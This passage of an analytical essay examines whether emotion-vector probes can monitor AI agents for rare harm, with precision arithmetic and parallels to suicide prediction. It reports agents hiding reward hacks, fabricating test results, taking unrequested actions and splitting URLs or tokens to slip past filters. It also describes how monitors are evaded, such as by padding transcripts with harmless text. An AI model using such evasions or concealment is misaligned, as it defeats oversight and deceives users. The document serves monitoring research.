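Two later system cards contain relevant findings, although neither reports this test in its analysis of misbehaviour. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described probes for emotions, dishonesty and reward hacking, run on training transcripts. A "feeling bored" probe unexpectedly flagged a reward hack. A coding agent had found the finished solution to its task in the project's history, which the task didn't forbid it to consult. It used the solution, presented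 its choices as ordinary engineering, and didn't mention the source in its report.

Here a boredom probe did flag a quiet form of cheating. But few people would have chosen boredom as a warning sign, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless sessions the probe flagged.

The June card also describes a more obvious violation. The model's instructions forbade direct internet access. After its first request failed, the model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, then split the web address into fragments to get it past the filter. A tool that turns activations into text described this as a deliberate trick. Anthropic gives no emotion scores for the episode.

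In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 used similar text descriptions to study misbehaviour. In one example, the model reported that its new game strategy "wins decisively" in tests it had never run. The descriptions indicated that it was inventing the results. This analysis also includes no emotion scores.

The September card describes tasks that would suit a larger version of Peiris's test. Anthropic gave models coding problems whose solutions had leaked into the project files, and Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Researchers could run emotion probes on these tasks and compare runs where the model disclosed its source with runs where it didn't.

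### When the model sees nothing wrong

Some harmful actions may produce no affect-like signal because the model doesn't represent them as wrong. In one Mythos Preview session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed with the decision, then left a place in the script where the user could add the setting later, but the classifier blocked that too. Features for secrecy and policy violations had become active, but the verbaliser described the model as treating its workaround as legitimate.

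Anthropic found a related pattern in an early version of Mythos 5.1. The model sometimes took consequential actions the user hadn't requested, while its activations represented the user as having approved them. Anthropic also tests for seriously harmful actions that a model takes after deciding its surroundings aren't real. An agent that believes it has permission, or that it is in a simulation, has no obvious reason to show guilt or desperation. This is an inference, because these examples don't include emotion scores. It is consistent with the CheatBench result, where the rules were vague and task badness gave no early warning.

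### Harmless runs that raise the score

Distressed users can cause false alarms. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user mixed technical terms nonsensically and complained that an algorithm was returning "blue values". The "afraid" vector became active as Claude considered whether the user was unwell, and the "loving" vector rose as it planned a patient reply. In the June system card, a "feeling anxious" probe flagged a session in which a furious writer swore at the model over drafting errors. The model did nothing dangerous in either case.

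Scoring only the model's own turns doesn't remove this problem, because a suitable reply often deals with the user's trouble. Anthropic had Mythos Preview compare thousands of tasks in pairs, choosing the one that seemed more helpful each time, and then recorded emotion scores just before the model began each task. Of the emotions measured, "desperate" had the strongest positive correlation with a task's helpfulness rating (r = 0.48), probably because many of the most helpful tasks involve people in desperate circumstances.

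Fiction causes similar trouble because the vectors track whichever character the text is about. When Anthropic examined the training transcripts with the highest emotion scores, most of the activity came from role-play, other deliberately emotional writing, or material in the prompt. Its monitoring of Mythos Preview's training had the same problem with sparse autoencoder features. The system flagged transcripts whose peak score reached the 99th percentile of a reference set, and a Claude model then grouped them so that researchers could discard groups that involved only reading or fiction. This filtering is possible because the cause of the high score is visible in the text.

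False alarms from hard but honest work are more difficult to filter out. The "desperate" vector became active when Claude noticed that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. The "panicked" vector responded to a frozen interface and to a customer list with 21 names when the document gave the total as 20. The "paranoid" and "hysterical" vectors responded when the model repeatedly checked its own answers, which is often what a user wants.

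Failure also accounts for most of the negative emotion that Claude expresses in its replies. On Anthropic's chat service, 1.7% of conversations showed negative emotion, and 97% of those involved both a failed task and criticism from the user. These figures come from a classifier that reads text, so they don't give the false-positive rate of an activation probe, but they do show the kind of conversation such a probe would often encounter. A monitor can ignore fiction and miss little, but if it ignored failure, it would also miss the cases in which pressure leads to cheating.

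Sometimes it isn't clear whether an alarm is false. In the Mythos Preview run with the broken command-line tool, the model apologized after 847 attempts, and the "sorry" score rose as it drafted the apology. The model hadn't faked an answer, so an alarm from a monitor meant to catch reward hacking would have been false. But the model's workarounds included opening network ports and trying to send data through internet address lookups, which a security team might well want to know about.

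The most awkward false alarms happen when the model behaves well. In one case, a user asked for features to maximise engagement among a mobile game's young, lower-income players, who already spent heavily on its chance-based elements. The "angry" vector stayed active while Claude reasoned about the harm, weakened as Claude refused, and weakened further when Claude offered other help. Anthropic found the same vector active in other refusals of harmful requests. A monitor that treats anger as a danger sign would therefore flag the model for recognising a bad request. The destructive coding sessions present the same problem, because frustration and paranoia made the model more likely to stop and think.

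The table shows what a monitor might detect for each of four kinds of harm. The ratings in the last column are judgements about the published evidence.

| Type of harm | Expected signal | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure-driven cheating | Desperation or task badness rises before the cheat | Moderate: a clear rise in Qwen and a smaller one in Gemma, but none in GPT-OSS; selected examples in Claude |
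| Confident destruction | Positive emotions are higher and negative ones lower, so a distress alarm stays quiet | Moderate for the average pattern, which steering supports in an early version of one model; no evidence on individual runs |
| Calm concealment | Unknown; perhaps excitement during planning, then little or nothing | Very weak: two published cover-ups without emotion scores, and one quiet reward hack that a boredom probe flagged |
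| Actions the model does not see as wrong | Probably no distinctive signal | Weak: mostly inference from a few cases, plus Gemma's lack of early warning on CheatBench |

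## Working out how many alarms will be false

A monitor for rare harm can look accurate in testing and still produce almost nothing but false alarms on real traffic. The share of alarms that are false depends on the monitor's error rates, how common the harm is, and what the developer counts as harmful and as one case. A developer can do much of this calculation with simple arithmetic before building anything.

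### What counts as a harmful action

The definition of a harmful action comes first because it can change the base rate by a factor of hundreds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4. In simulated coding work, an automated monitor flagged 13.62% of GPT-6 Astra's tasks at severity 1 or 2, which include overstating how well the work went, and 0.063% at severity 3 or above. Severity 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. No task reached severity 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

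The definition also has to match what the signal can detect. In one of OpenAI's severity 3 examples, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding work to overeagerness and a loose reading of instructions, neither of which has to involve desperation. Suppose half of all harmful runs involve no distress, and a monitor catches none of those and 80% of the rest. Its sensitivity to harmful runs is then 40%, whatever it scored in a test that used only desperate models.

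The clearest results on affect-like signals concern models that edit software tests, which many developers would probably consider less serious than deleting a customer's database. A developer can't combine the sensitivity measured for the first kind of harm with the base rate of the second.

### Why the unit should be a run

When an alarm goes off, someone has to examine the run or interrupt it. The false-positive rate that matters is therefore the share of harmless runs that raise an alarm at any point. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, makes this argument about activation probes, which researchers usually test on individual dataset rows even though operators have to deal with false alarms task by task.

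Harm can also be hard to see in any single step. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked one attempt because it contained an authentication token. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and reassembled them when the code ran. Each step could look acceptable on its own. After incidents like this, OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions.

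Retries complicate the choice of unit. If a service automatically attempts a failed task ten times, an operator may count the ten attempts as one case. Gao used that unit in one test.

Developers often publish rates per completion (a single response from the model), and a run can contain hundreds of completions. If 0.01% of completions are harmful and every run has 100 completions, the share of harmful runs could be from 0.01% to 1%. It is 0.01% if the harmful completions fill a few runs entirely, and 1% if each occurs in a different run.

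### How often deployed agents misbehave

OpenAI's system card gives the most detailed estimate. The company took 54,218 tasks that employees had given to its coding agent, Codex, and had the new model, GPT-6 Astra, rewrite the final turn of each conversation while another language model simulated the tools' responses. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, or 0.135%. With only 34 flags, Astra's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.04% to 0.09%.

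These figures could be too high or too low because an automated monitor assigned the flags and may have made mistakes. OpenAI also simulated only the final turn, so the count excludes any harmful actions earlier in a run. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, so the model may have behaved better in the simulations.

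Live monitoring has produced lower rates. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) covers a system that reviewed tens of millions of runs over five months. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, at most around 0.01% of runs, and many of those came from deliberate tests. It raised none at the highest severity.

Anthropic found attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to bypass a network block in less than 0.01% of monitored completions. It reports the same upper limit, also per completion, for attempts by Claude Opus 5 to circumvent safety classifiers or network restrictions, and for cases of Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safeguards.

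From here on, the example is the service described earlier, which has 10 seriously harmful runs among 1,000,000 a day, a base rate of 0.001%. That is about a sixtieth of the rate at which OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra's simulated tasks. A rate this low would fit a stricter definition of harm, such as irreversible damage, but these sources give no separate rate for that. The published figures also come mostly from the companies' own staff and evaluations, and OpenAI warns that its simulation doesn't directly measure the safety of external use.

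### The cases nobody detects

All of these rates depend on what a monitor noticed. If a monitor has sensitivity $s$ and false-positive rate $f$, and the true base rate is $\pi$, it flags a share $r$ of all runs:

$$r = s\pi + f(1-\pi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose a monitor flags 1% of runs and has a sensitivity of 80%. If its false-positive rate is 0.5%, the true base rate is about 0.6%, but if its false-positive rate is 1%, the base rate is zero and every flag is false. A small error in the false-positive rate can therefore account for the entire estimated base rate, and developers rarely know the false-positive rate that precisely.

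Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) shows that extensive monitoring can still leave much uncertainty. When Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview, text-reading monitors flagged 0.3% to 1.2% of the traffic they covered. A second stage discarded 95% of one monitor's flags, and researchers read about 50 runs a week. The first stage flagged two incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the second stage did not pass them on.

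The monitors' sensitivity also varied widely. One version caught all of a set of synthetic transcripts in which a model behaved dangerously, but almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy a human tester had found. On a harder benchmark, its detection rate was 87%, but this fell to 32% when testers placed 200,000 tokens of harmless text on each side of the harmful passage. However, Anthropic notes that its real monitor has an easier task because it checks a run many times.

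The number of flags can also fall because detection has become worse. OpenAI's monitor judges misbehaviour partly from a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than earlier models' reasoning to contain incriminating information. OpenAI expects highly destructive actions to be visible without the reasoning, but not subtler ones such as deliberately poor work. So some of the drop from 73 flags to 34 may come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects.

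Reviewers can estimate how much harm goes unflagged by reading a random sample of unflagged runs, but when harm is rare, the sample has to be very large. If they read 10,000 runs and find no harm, the rate of missed harm could still be as high as about 0.03%, since the usual 95% upper limit is three divided by the sample size. In the running example, that limit would allow 300 missed cases a day, though the assumed total is only 10. Lowering the limit to 10 a day would take about 300,000 runs with no harm found, even if reviewers never overlooked any. Calculating precision for several plausible base rates therefore makes more sense than relying on one.

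### From the base rate to precision

If the monitor in the running example has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, it catches 8 of the 10 harmful runs each day. It also flags 1% of the 999,990 harmless runs, or about 10,000. Its precision is 8 out of about 10,008, or 0.08%.

Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation in general terms:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

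The version in odds is easier to use. The odds of harm are the number of harmful runs divided by the number of harmless ones, and an alarm multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, $s/f$:

$$\text{odds after an alarm} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{s}{f}$$

Here the odds of harm start at about 1 to 100,000. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.01, or 80, so an alarm multiplies those odds by 80, to 80 to 100,000, or 1 to 1,250. Harm was so unlikely beforehand that, even after an alarm, the run is still almost certainly harmless.

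The table shows a monitor's precision at three base rates, assuming 80% sensitivity. The last column uses the rate of severity 3 flags for Astra as the base rate, treating each flag as a true case.

| False-positive rate | 10 harmful runs a day (0.001%) | 100 a day (0.01%) | 630 a day (0.063%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 7% | 34% |
| 0.01% | 7% | 44% | 83% |
| 0.001% | 44% | 89% | 98% |

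When harm is rare, cutting the false-positive rate tenfold improves precision about as much as a tenfold rise in the base rate would. Improving sensitivity helps far less, because catching every harmful run would raise true alarms only from 8 to 10. In the first column, the false-positive rate must fall to about 0.0008%, or one false alarm per 125,000 harmless runs, before half of the alarms are true.

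The same monitor would do very well on common misbehaviour. If the misbehaviour were as common as Astra's severity 1 and 2 flags (13.62%), 93% of the monitor's alarms would be true, even with a false-positive rate of 1%. A developer could therefore find the monitor useful for catching inflated progress reports but nearly useless for catching serious damage. Doctors who try to predict suicide, which is also rare, face the same problem, as the next section explains.

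An alarm with low precision can still be useful if a second check can screen its flags with little extra work. In a small test, Anthropic inserted five harmful transcripts into a day of traffic, and its second stage surfaced four of them. That stage discards 95% of the flags it receives, and nearly all of the flags it receives are presumably false, so its likelihood ratio is roughly 0.80/0.05, or 16. Placed after the monitor in the running example, it would leave about 6 true alarms and 500 false ones, a precision of 1.3%. This assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. The 80% sensitivity is also very uncertain, because a stage with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 28% to 99% could plausibly have caught four out of five.

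### What an AUROC of 0.77 would mean

None of the calculations so far used the error rates of a real affect-like signal. The closest available figure is the AUROC of 0.77 that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found when they compared the rise in task badness between Qwen's cheating and honest runs. Calculating the sensitivity at a given false-positive rate from an AUROC requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed.

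The simplest assumption is that scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is then

$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

and the sensitivity at false-positive rate $f$ is

$$s = \Phi\left(d - \Phi^{-1}(1-f)\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $x$ standard deviations above its average, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. An AUROC of 0.77 means the averages for harmful and harmless runs are 1.04 standard deviations apart. To flag only 1% of harmless runs, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above their average, which is 1.28 above the average for harmful runs. Only 10% of harmful runs score that high.

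In the running example, the monitor would therefore raise one true alarm and 10,000 false ones a day. The table repeats the calculation for better probes and a stricter threshold.

| AUROC | Sensitivity with 10,000 false alarms a day (1%) | Sensitivity with 100 false alarms a day (0.01%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 0.96 | 56% | 11% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 33% |

At the stricter threshold, a probe with an AUROC of 0.77 would raise about 2,700 false alarms for every true one, and a true one about every 27 days. A probe would need an AUROC of about 0.9999 to catch 80% of the harmful runs with half of its alarms true.

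Real scores may not follow the normal distributions that the formula assumes, and the error can be large. Gao reports the sensitivity of several probes at thresholds chosen to allow 5% false alarms. For a probe that identified high-stakes inputs with an AUROC of 0.957, the formula predicts a sensitivity of 78%, but the measured sensitivity was 64%. For one that predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.935, the formula predicts 69%, close to the measured 72%.

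A third test went much worse. Gao used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in a tool's output is meant to hijack an agent. A probe that predicted whether the agent would carry out the planted instructions had an AUROC of 0.922. Its alarm threshold allowed false alarms in 5% of cases, each consisting of ten attempts at the same task. If the attempts were independent, this would allow a false-positive rate of about 0.5% per attempt, at which the formula predicts a sensitivity of 29%. The probe detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao had required at least 40 such cases and considers the test too small for a firm conclusion, but the result is still a reason not to infer performance at a strict threshold from an AUROC.

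The figure of 0.77 has a different problem, which is that it probably understates how well the signal would work on ordinary traffic. The honest runs in that comparison were failing at the same impossible task. Ordinary traffic also contains many easy runs in which task badness probably stays low, so those runs should be easier for the monitor to clear.

Suppose that 5% of the service's harmless runs and all of its harmful ones involve a long struggle, and that runs without one never raise an alarm. The monitor could then flag 20% of the harmless runs that involve a struggle while keeping its overall false-positive rate at 1%. Under the same normality assumption, this looser threshold would catch 58% of the harmful runs instead of 10%. The monitor would raise about 6 true alarms a day and 10,000 false ones, so precision would clearly improve but remain below 0.1%.

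Against this, the figure of 0.77 rests on one measurement per run, and a live monitor has to keep checking.

### How repeated checks add up

If each check of a harmless run has a probability $p$ of raising a false alarm, and the $n$ checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A false-positive rate of 0.1% per step flags 18% of harmless runs when each run has 200 independent steps. In the running example, that is about 180,000 runs a day. To flag only 0.01% of harmless runs, the rate per step would have to be about one in two million.

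Steps in a real run aren't independent. A difficult task stays difficult, and a score averaged over the last 2,000 tokens changes slowly, so false alarms tend to cluster in the same runs, which lowers the number of runs the monitor flags. Gao points out that without any assumption about independence, the rate for a run can lie anywhere between $p$ and $np$, which in this example is between 0.1% and 20%. A developer can't work out the true figure from the rate per step, and has to take the highest score in each harmless run and count how many exceed the threshold.

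Repeated checks inflate sensitivity too. A monitor that raises alarms at random in 18% of harmless runs will also raise them in about 18% of harmful runs of the same length, and a careless evaluator would count those as successes. The monitor's likelihood ratio is 1, so its alarms carry no information about whether a run is harmful. A fair test must compare harmful runs with harmless ones that were checked as many times.

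Using more probes also increases false alarms. If a developer monitors all 171 of Anthropic's emotion vectors and each has an independent false-positive rate of 0.1%, at least one will raise a false alarm in 16% of harmless runs. Repeated checks would raise that figure.

Requiring several probes to agree helps less than one might expect. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that compares each person with 1,000 suspicious attributes. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance of matching 15 attributes named in advance is about 3 in $10^{35}$. The chance of matching at least 15 of the 1,000 is 0.0226%, or about 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people.

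Pollanen's calculation treats the attributes as independent, but related emotion vectors such as "panicked" and "desperate" probably rise together. If one probe is enough to raise an alarm, this overlap reduces the number of runs flagged. If an alarm requires many probes at once, the overlap usually makes false alarms more common, because one stressful passage can activate the whole group.

### Why a score of 0.99 can mean one in a thousand

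Some probes produce a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. Researchers often train them on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, because a random sample of traffic would contain almost no harmful ones. The probe's output therefore estimates how likely a run would be to be harmful if half of all runs were harmful.

A score of 0.99 from such a probe means odds of 99 to 1. Since the training odds were even, the evidence in the activations has a likelihood ratio of 99. In the running example, this raises the odds of harm from 1 to 100,000 to 99 to 100,000, a probability of about 0.1%. For an even chance of harm, the score would have to be about 0.99999.

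The general correction is simplest in log-odds, written $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If $\pi_{\text{train}}$ is the share of harmful examples in training and $\pi_{\text{live}}$ is the base rate in deployment, then

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{live}}) = \operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{train}}) + \operatorname{logit}(\pi_{\text{live}}) - \operatorname{logit}(\pi_{\text{train}})$$

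For the score of 0.99, the three terms are 4.6, −11.5 and 0, which add up to log-odds of −6.9, or a probability of about 0.1%. If only 10% of the training examples had been harmful, the same score would be stronger evidence, and the corrected probability would be about 0.9%. The correction moves every score by the same amount in log-odds, so it leaves the ranking of runs and the AUROC unchanged. A projection onto an emotion vector isn't a probability, so before applying the correction, a developer must first fit a model that converts projections into probabilities, using runs with known outcomes.

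The formula assumes that the original scores were accurate for the training mixture. Probes often violate this assumption, because a classifier with thousands of activations and only a few hundred examples can fit its training data almost perfectly and produce extreme scores. If only 90% of the runs that scored 0.99 in balanced test data were harmful, the likelihood ratio would be 9 instead of 99, and the corrected risk would fall to about 0.009%.

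The other assumption is that only the proportions of harmful and harmless runs change between training and deployment. Harmful runs in live traffic must produce the same range of activations as harmful runs in training, and the same must hold for harmless runs. This is doubtful for a probe trained on impossible coding tasks and used on a service where people also write fiction and ask for help in a crisis. Adjusting for the base rate cannot correct for that difference. Uncertainty about the base rate also carries over almost unchanged to small corrected probabilities, so if harm is ten times more common than assumed, those probabilities should be about ten times higher.

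### Checking calibration when events are few

A monitor is calibrated if, among runs it gives a 0.1% risk, about one in a thousand turns out to be harmful. Common summary measures test this poorly when harm is rare. Expected calibration error groups runs by predicted risk and averages the gaps between predicted and observed rates, weighted by the number of runs in each group. The Brier score averages the squared errors of the predictions. For both measures, 0 is perfect. A monitor that gives every run a risk of zero detects nothing, but in the running example its expected calibration error would be only 0.001 percentage points and its Brier score would be 0.00001.

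A more useful first check is to add up the predicted risks over a set of runs and compare the total with the number of harmful runs that reviewers confirm. If the total is 10 and the predictions are right, chance alone could easily produce anything from 4 to 17 confirmed cases. Finding 6 would therefore be very little evidence that the predictions are wrong, but 40 would show that the monitor badly underestimates risk.

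Reviewers learn more from high-scoring runs. If they read 10,000 runs with a predicted risk of 0.1%, they should find about 10 harmful ones, whereas 10,000 randomly chosen runs would have only about a 10% chance of including any. They still need a random sample of low-scoring runs to look for missed harm, and should weight each run by the inverse of its chance of being chosen. Otherwise the high-scoring runs will make harm seem far more common than it is.

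With several dozen confirmed cases, a developer can fit a line that relates the predicted log-odds to what happened:

$$\operatorname{logit}(P(\text{harm})) = a + b\,\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{live}})$$

Perfect calibration gives $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. A value of $b$ below 1 means the scores are too extreme, a common result of training on too few examples. If $b$ is close to 1 and $a$ isn't 0, the most likely explanation is a wrong base rate, which is easy to correct. Estimating two numbers takes fewer cases than estimating a separate rate for every level of risk, though with only ten cases even these two estimates would be unreliable.

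Before a service has any confirmed cases of harm, a developer can check the two parts of the likelihood ratio separately. Almost all real traffic is harmless, so the developer can use it to measure the false-positive rate, which is how often harmless runs reach a given score. This measurement can be quite precise, although a few undetected harmful runs among the highest scores could distort it at very strict thresholds. The developer can use staged harmful runs to estimate sensitivity, which is how often harmful runs reach the same score. The accuracy of that estimate depends on whether staged harm resembles real harm, and a model that recognises a test may not produce the same signals.

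## Lessons from predicting rare harm in people

Psychiatrists have tried for decades to identify patients who will die by suicide. Their problem resembles that of monitoring AI agents because the harm is rare and severe. Many people with warning signs never come to harm, and some of those who die showed no signs that anyone noticed. Researchers have followed millions of patients to see whether the predictions came true, but nobody has yet done this on that scale for affect-like signals.

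### Suicide prediction models

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. The studies used machine learning to predict suicide, or self-harm that led to hospital treatment, mostly from health records, insurance claims and national registers. In studies that followed whole groups of patients over time, the models for suicide had an AUROC of 0.69. They flagged about 45% of the people who later died by suicide and 5% of those who didn't. Across outcomes, the pooled likelihood ratios ranged from 6.5 to 9.9.

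Spittal and colleagues then calculated what such ratios would mean in populations with different base rates.

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Precision at a likelihood ratio of 6 | At 10 | At 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 20% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 11% | 17% | 51% |
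| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 53% | 66% | 91% |

In the general population, about 999 of every 1,000 people flagged would not die by suicide within the year. At the same likelihood ratios, most flags in the last row would be correct. The column for a likelihood ratio of 50 is hypothetical, since no pooled ratio reached 10.

The running example has a base rate of 0.001%, a tenth of the lowest base rate in the table. Its monitor had a likelihood ratio of 80, about eight times that of the suicide models. Task badness in Qwen looks closer to the suicide models, with an estimated likelihood ratio of about 10 at a false-positive rate of 1%.

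A study's design also affected how well its model appeared to perform. Some researchers compared people who had harmed themselves with a separately chosen group who hadn't, often in equal numbers. For self-harm, these studies had a pooled AUROC of 0.93 and a sensitivity of 82%. In studies that followed whole groups, the corresponding figures were 0.80 and 46%. Much of the gap may come from easy comparisons. One study compared emergency patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people. Probe researchers often build their test sets in a similar way, so their choice of harmless runs matters. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues made a hard comparison by using honest runs that were failing.

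Doctors deciding whether to admit someone usually need to know the risk over the next few days. A shorter period makes the event rarer. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) illustrates the effect on false alarms with patients who have just left a psychiatric hospital. With an assumed sensitivity of 56% and a false-positive rate of 21%, an assessment would give about 77 false alarms for each true one over a year, and about 4,600 over a single day.

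That calculation holds the accuracy of the assessment constant, which probably wouldn't be true for an AI agent. Raghav's probe was far better at predicting whether Qwen was about to leak a secret than whether it would ever leak one. A monitor that predicts only the next action works with a lower base rate but can be much more accurate, so a developer has to work out which effect is larger.

### The double whammy

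Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, argue that rarity causes two separate problems.

Researchers need very large samples to build a model that predicts rare harm. Suppose that 1% of people without some risk factor die, and that the factor doubles the risk. If half of the population has the factor, a study needs more than 5,000 people for a 90% chance of detecting the effect. If a tenth of the population has it, the study needs more than 14,000. Models that combine many factors need even larger samples, and a common rule of thumb is at least ten deaths per factor. Fanshawe and Fazel mention a study that examined 2,978 factors in a dataset with only 222 suicide events.

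By the same rule, a probe that fits a weight to each of 5,000 activations would need 50,000 harmful runs. In the running example, collecting them would take almost 14 years, even if reviewers found every one. A probe can be trained on fewer if researchers restrict how much the weights can vary, but the shortage of real cases remains a serious constraint.

Affect-like signals have an advantage here because a developer can build an emotion vector without any harmful runs, and then has only one score to test as a predictor of harm. Much of this advantage disappears if the developer tries all 171 vectors and keeps whichever predicts best.

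The other problem remains however large the sample. To raise a risk of 1% to 10%, 25% or 50%, a model needs a likelihood ratio of 11, 33 or 99. Fanshawe and Fazel also express this as a relative risk, which is how many times more likely harm is after an alarm than without one:

$$\text{relative risk} = \frac{\text{precision} - \pi s}{\pi(1-s)}$$

With a base rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 50%, the relative risk must be 99 for half of the alarms to be true. In the running example, where the sensitivity is 80%, it must be about 250,000.

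Even the smaller effect size is rare in medicine. Fanshawe and Fazel cite a review suggesting that the best machine-learning methods for predicting suicide achieve the equivalent of an odds ratio of 12. Probes for an imminent act may do better. If scores were normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.96 would give a likelihood ratio of about 56 at a false-positive rate of 1%, though no affect-like signal has yet come close to that performance.

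### Suicidal thoughts and hopelessness

Health records mostly list events, such as diagnoses and earlier suicide attempts. The closest human equivalent of a desperation score is a measure of state of mind, and researchers have tested two obvious ones.

*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. The studies covered about 4.7 million people and 5,811 suicides. *Predicting suicide following self-harm* (Chan, Bhatti and colleagues, 2016) pooled four studies, with 4,302 people, of the Beck Hopelessness Scale, a questionnaire about a person's expectations of the future. It also pooled results for the Suicide Intent Scale, which rates how strongly someone meant to die during an earlier act of self-harm. The likelihood ratios in the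 table are calculated from the other two columns.

| Predictor of suicide | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts, all settings | 41% | 14% | 2.9 |
| Suicidal thoughts, psychiatric patients | 46% | 19% | 2.4 |
| Suicidal thoughts, other settings | 22% | 4% | 5.5 |
| Beck Hopelessness Scale | 80% | 54% | 1.5 |
| Suicide Intent Scale | 73% | 36% | 2.0 |

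Hopelessness, the state most like desperation, is the worst predictor of suicide. A high score would raise an estimated risk of 2% to about 3%. Suicidal thoughts predicted suicide with a precision of 1.7%, even though the studies followed people for nine years on average. Across the scales that Chan and colleagues reviewed, precision ranged from 1.3% to 16.7%, with follow-up of up to 15 years. They say some researchers probably chose their cut-off scores after seeing the results, which would make the scales look more accurate than they are.

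Suicidal thoughts had a higher likelihood ratio outside psychiatry, where fewer people have them. A sign loses much of its value where it is common. *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide* (Hayward, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) reports suicidal thoughts in 76.4% of emergency patients at a Scottish psychiatric service. Only two people died by suicide after 3,045 presentations and referrals to the service, too few to measure how well the thoughts predicted death. But even if both had reported suicidal thoughts, the likelihood ratio of a sign that common couldn't be much above 1.3 (1 divided by 0.764). Task badness has the same weakness when a monitor flags every run that reaches a fixed level, because most of Qwen's honest runs reached that level too.

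The content of suicidal thoughts also mattered. In McHugh and colleagues' data, having a suicide plan or making a threat multiplied the odds of suicide by 8.5, compared with 3.2 for unspecified suicidal thoughts, although only four studies looked at plans. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale has five levels of suicidal thinking, from a wish to be dead to an intention with a plan. Daray, Grendas and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of fatal and non-fatal suicide attempts*, found that each level multiplied the odds of a later non-fatal attempt by 1.46, so going from the lowest level to the highest would multiply them by about 4.5.

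This suggests that a desperation score might work better combined with a signal that the model is considering a particular harmful act, though the combination would give less advance warning. The selected examples from Claude fit this idea, since the "desperate" score rose most sharply as the model reasoned about a shortcut or about blackmail.

### People who said they were fine

About 60% of the people who died in McHugh and colleagues' studies had not expressed suicidal thoughts at the earlier assessment. They had not necessarily denied having such thoughts, and the assessment often took place years before the death, so the thoughts may have developed later.

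Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021) reports on psychologist Joseph Obegi's review of 22 studies. Roughly half of the people who died by suicide had denied having suicidal thoughts in the week or month before their death. In one of the studies, nearly 60% of people who had reported such thoughts in an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Obegi attributes much of this denial to fear of shame or hospitalization.

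An activation probe may have an advantage over a questionnaire here, because it doesn't depend on the model's written answers. Jhaveri and colleagues' results for Gemma give this some support.

However, not everyone who denies suicidal thoughts is hiding them. Teismann and colleagues cite surveys in which 11% to 17% of people who had attempted suicide reported neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan beforehand. A more direct measure of a state doesn't help when the state is absent. The two cover-ups by early versions of Claude Mythos Preview may also have happened without an emotional state to detect, but nobody can tell without emotion scores.

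### Fetal heart monitoring

Hospitals have long used electronic monitors to track the fetus's heart rate continuously during labour for signs of distress. Some patterns suggest a shortage of oxygen, which can injure the brain, and doctors may respond with an emergency caesarean.

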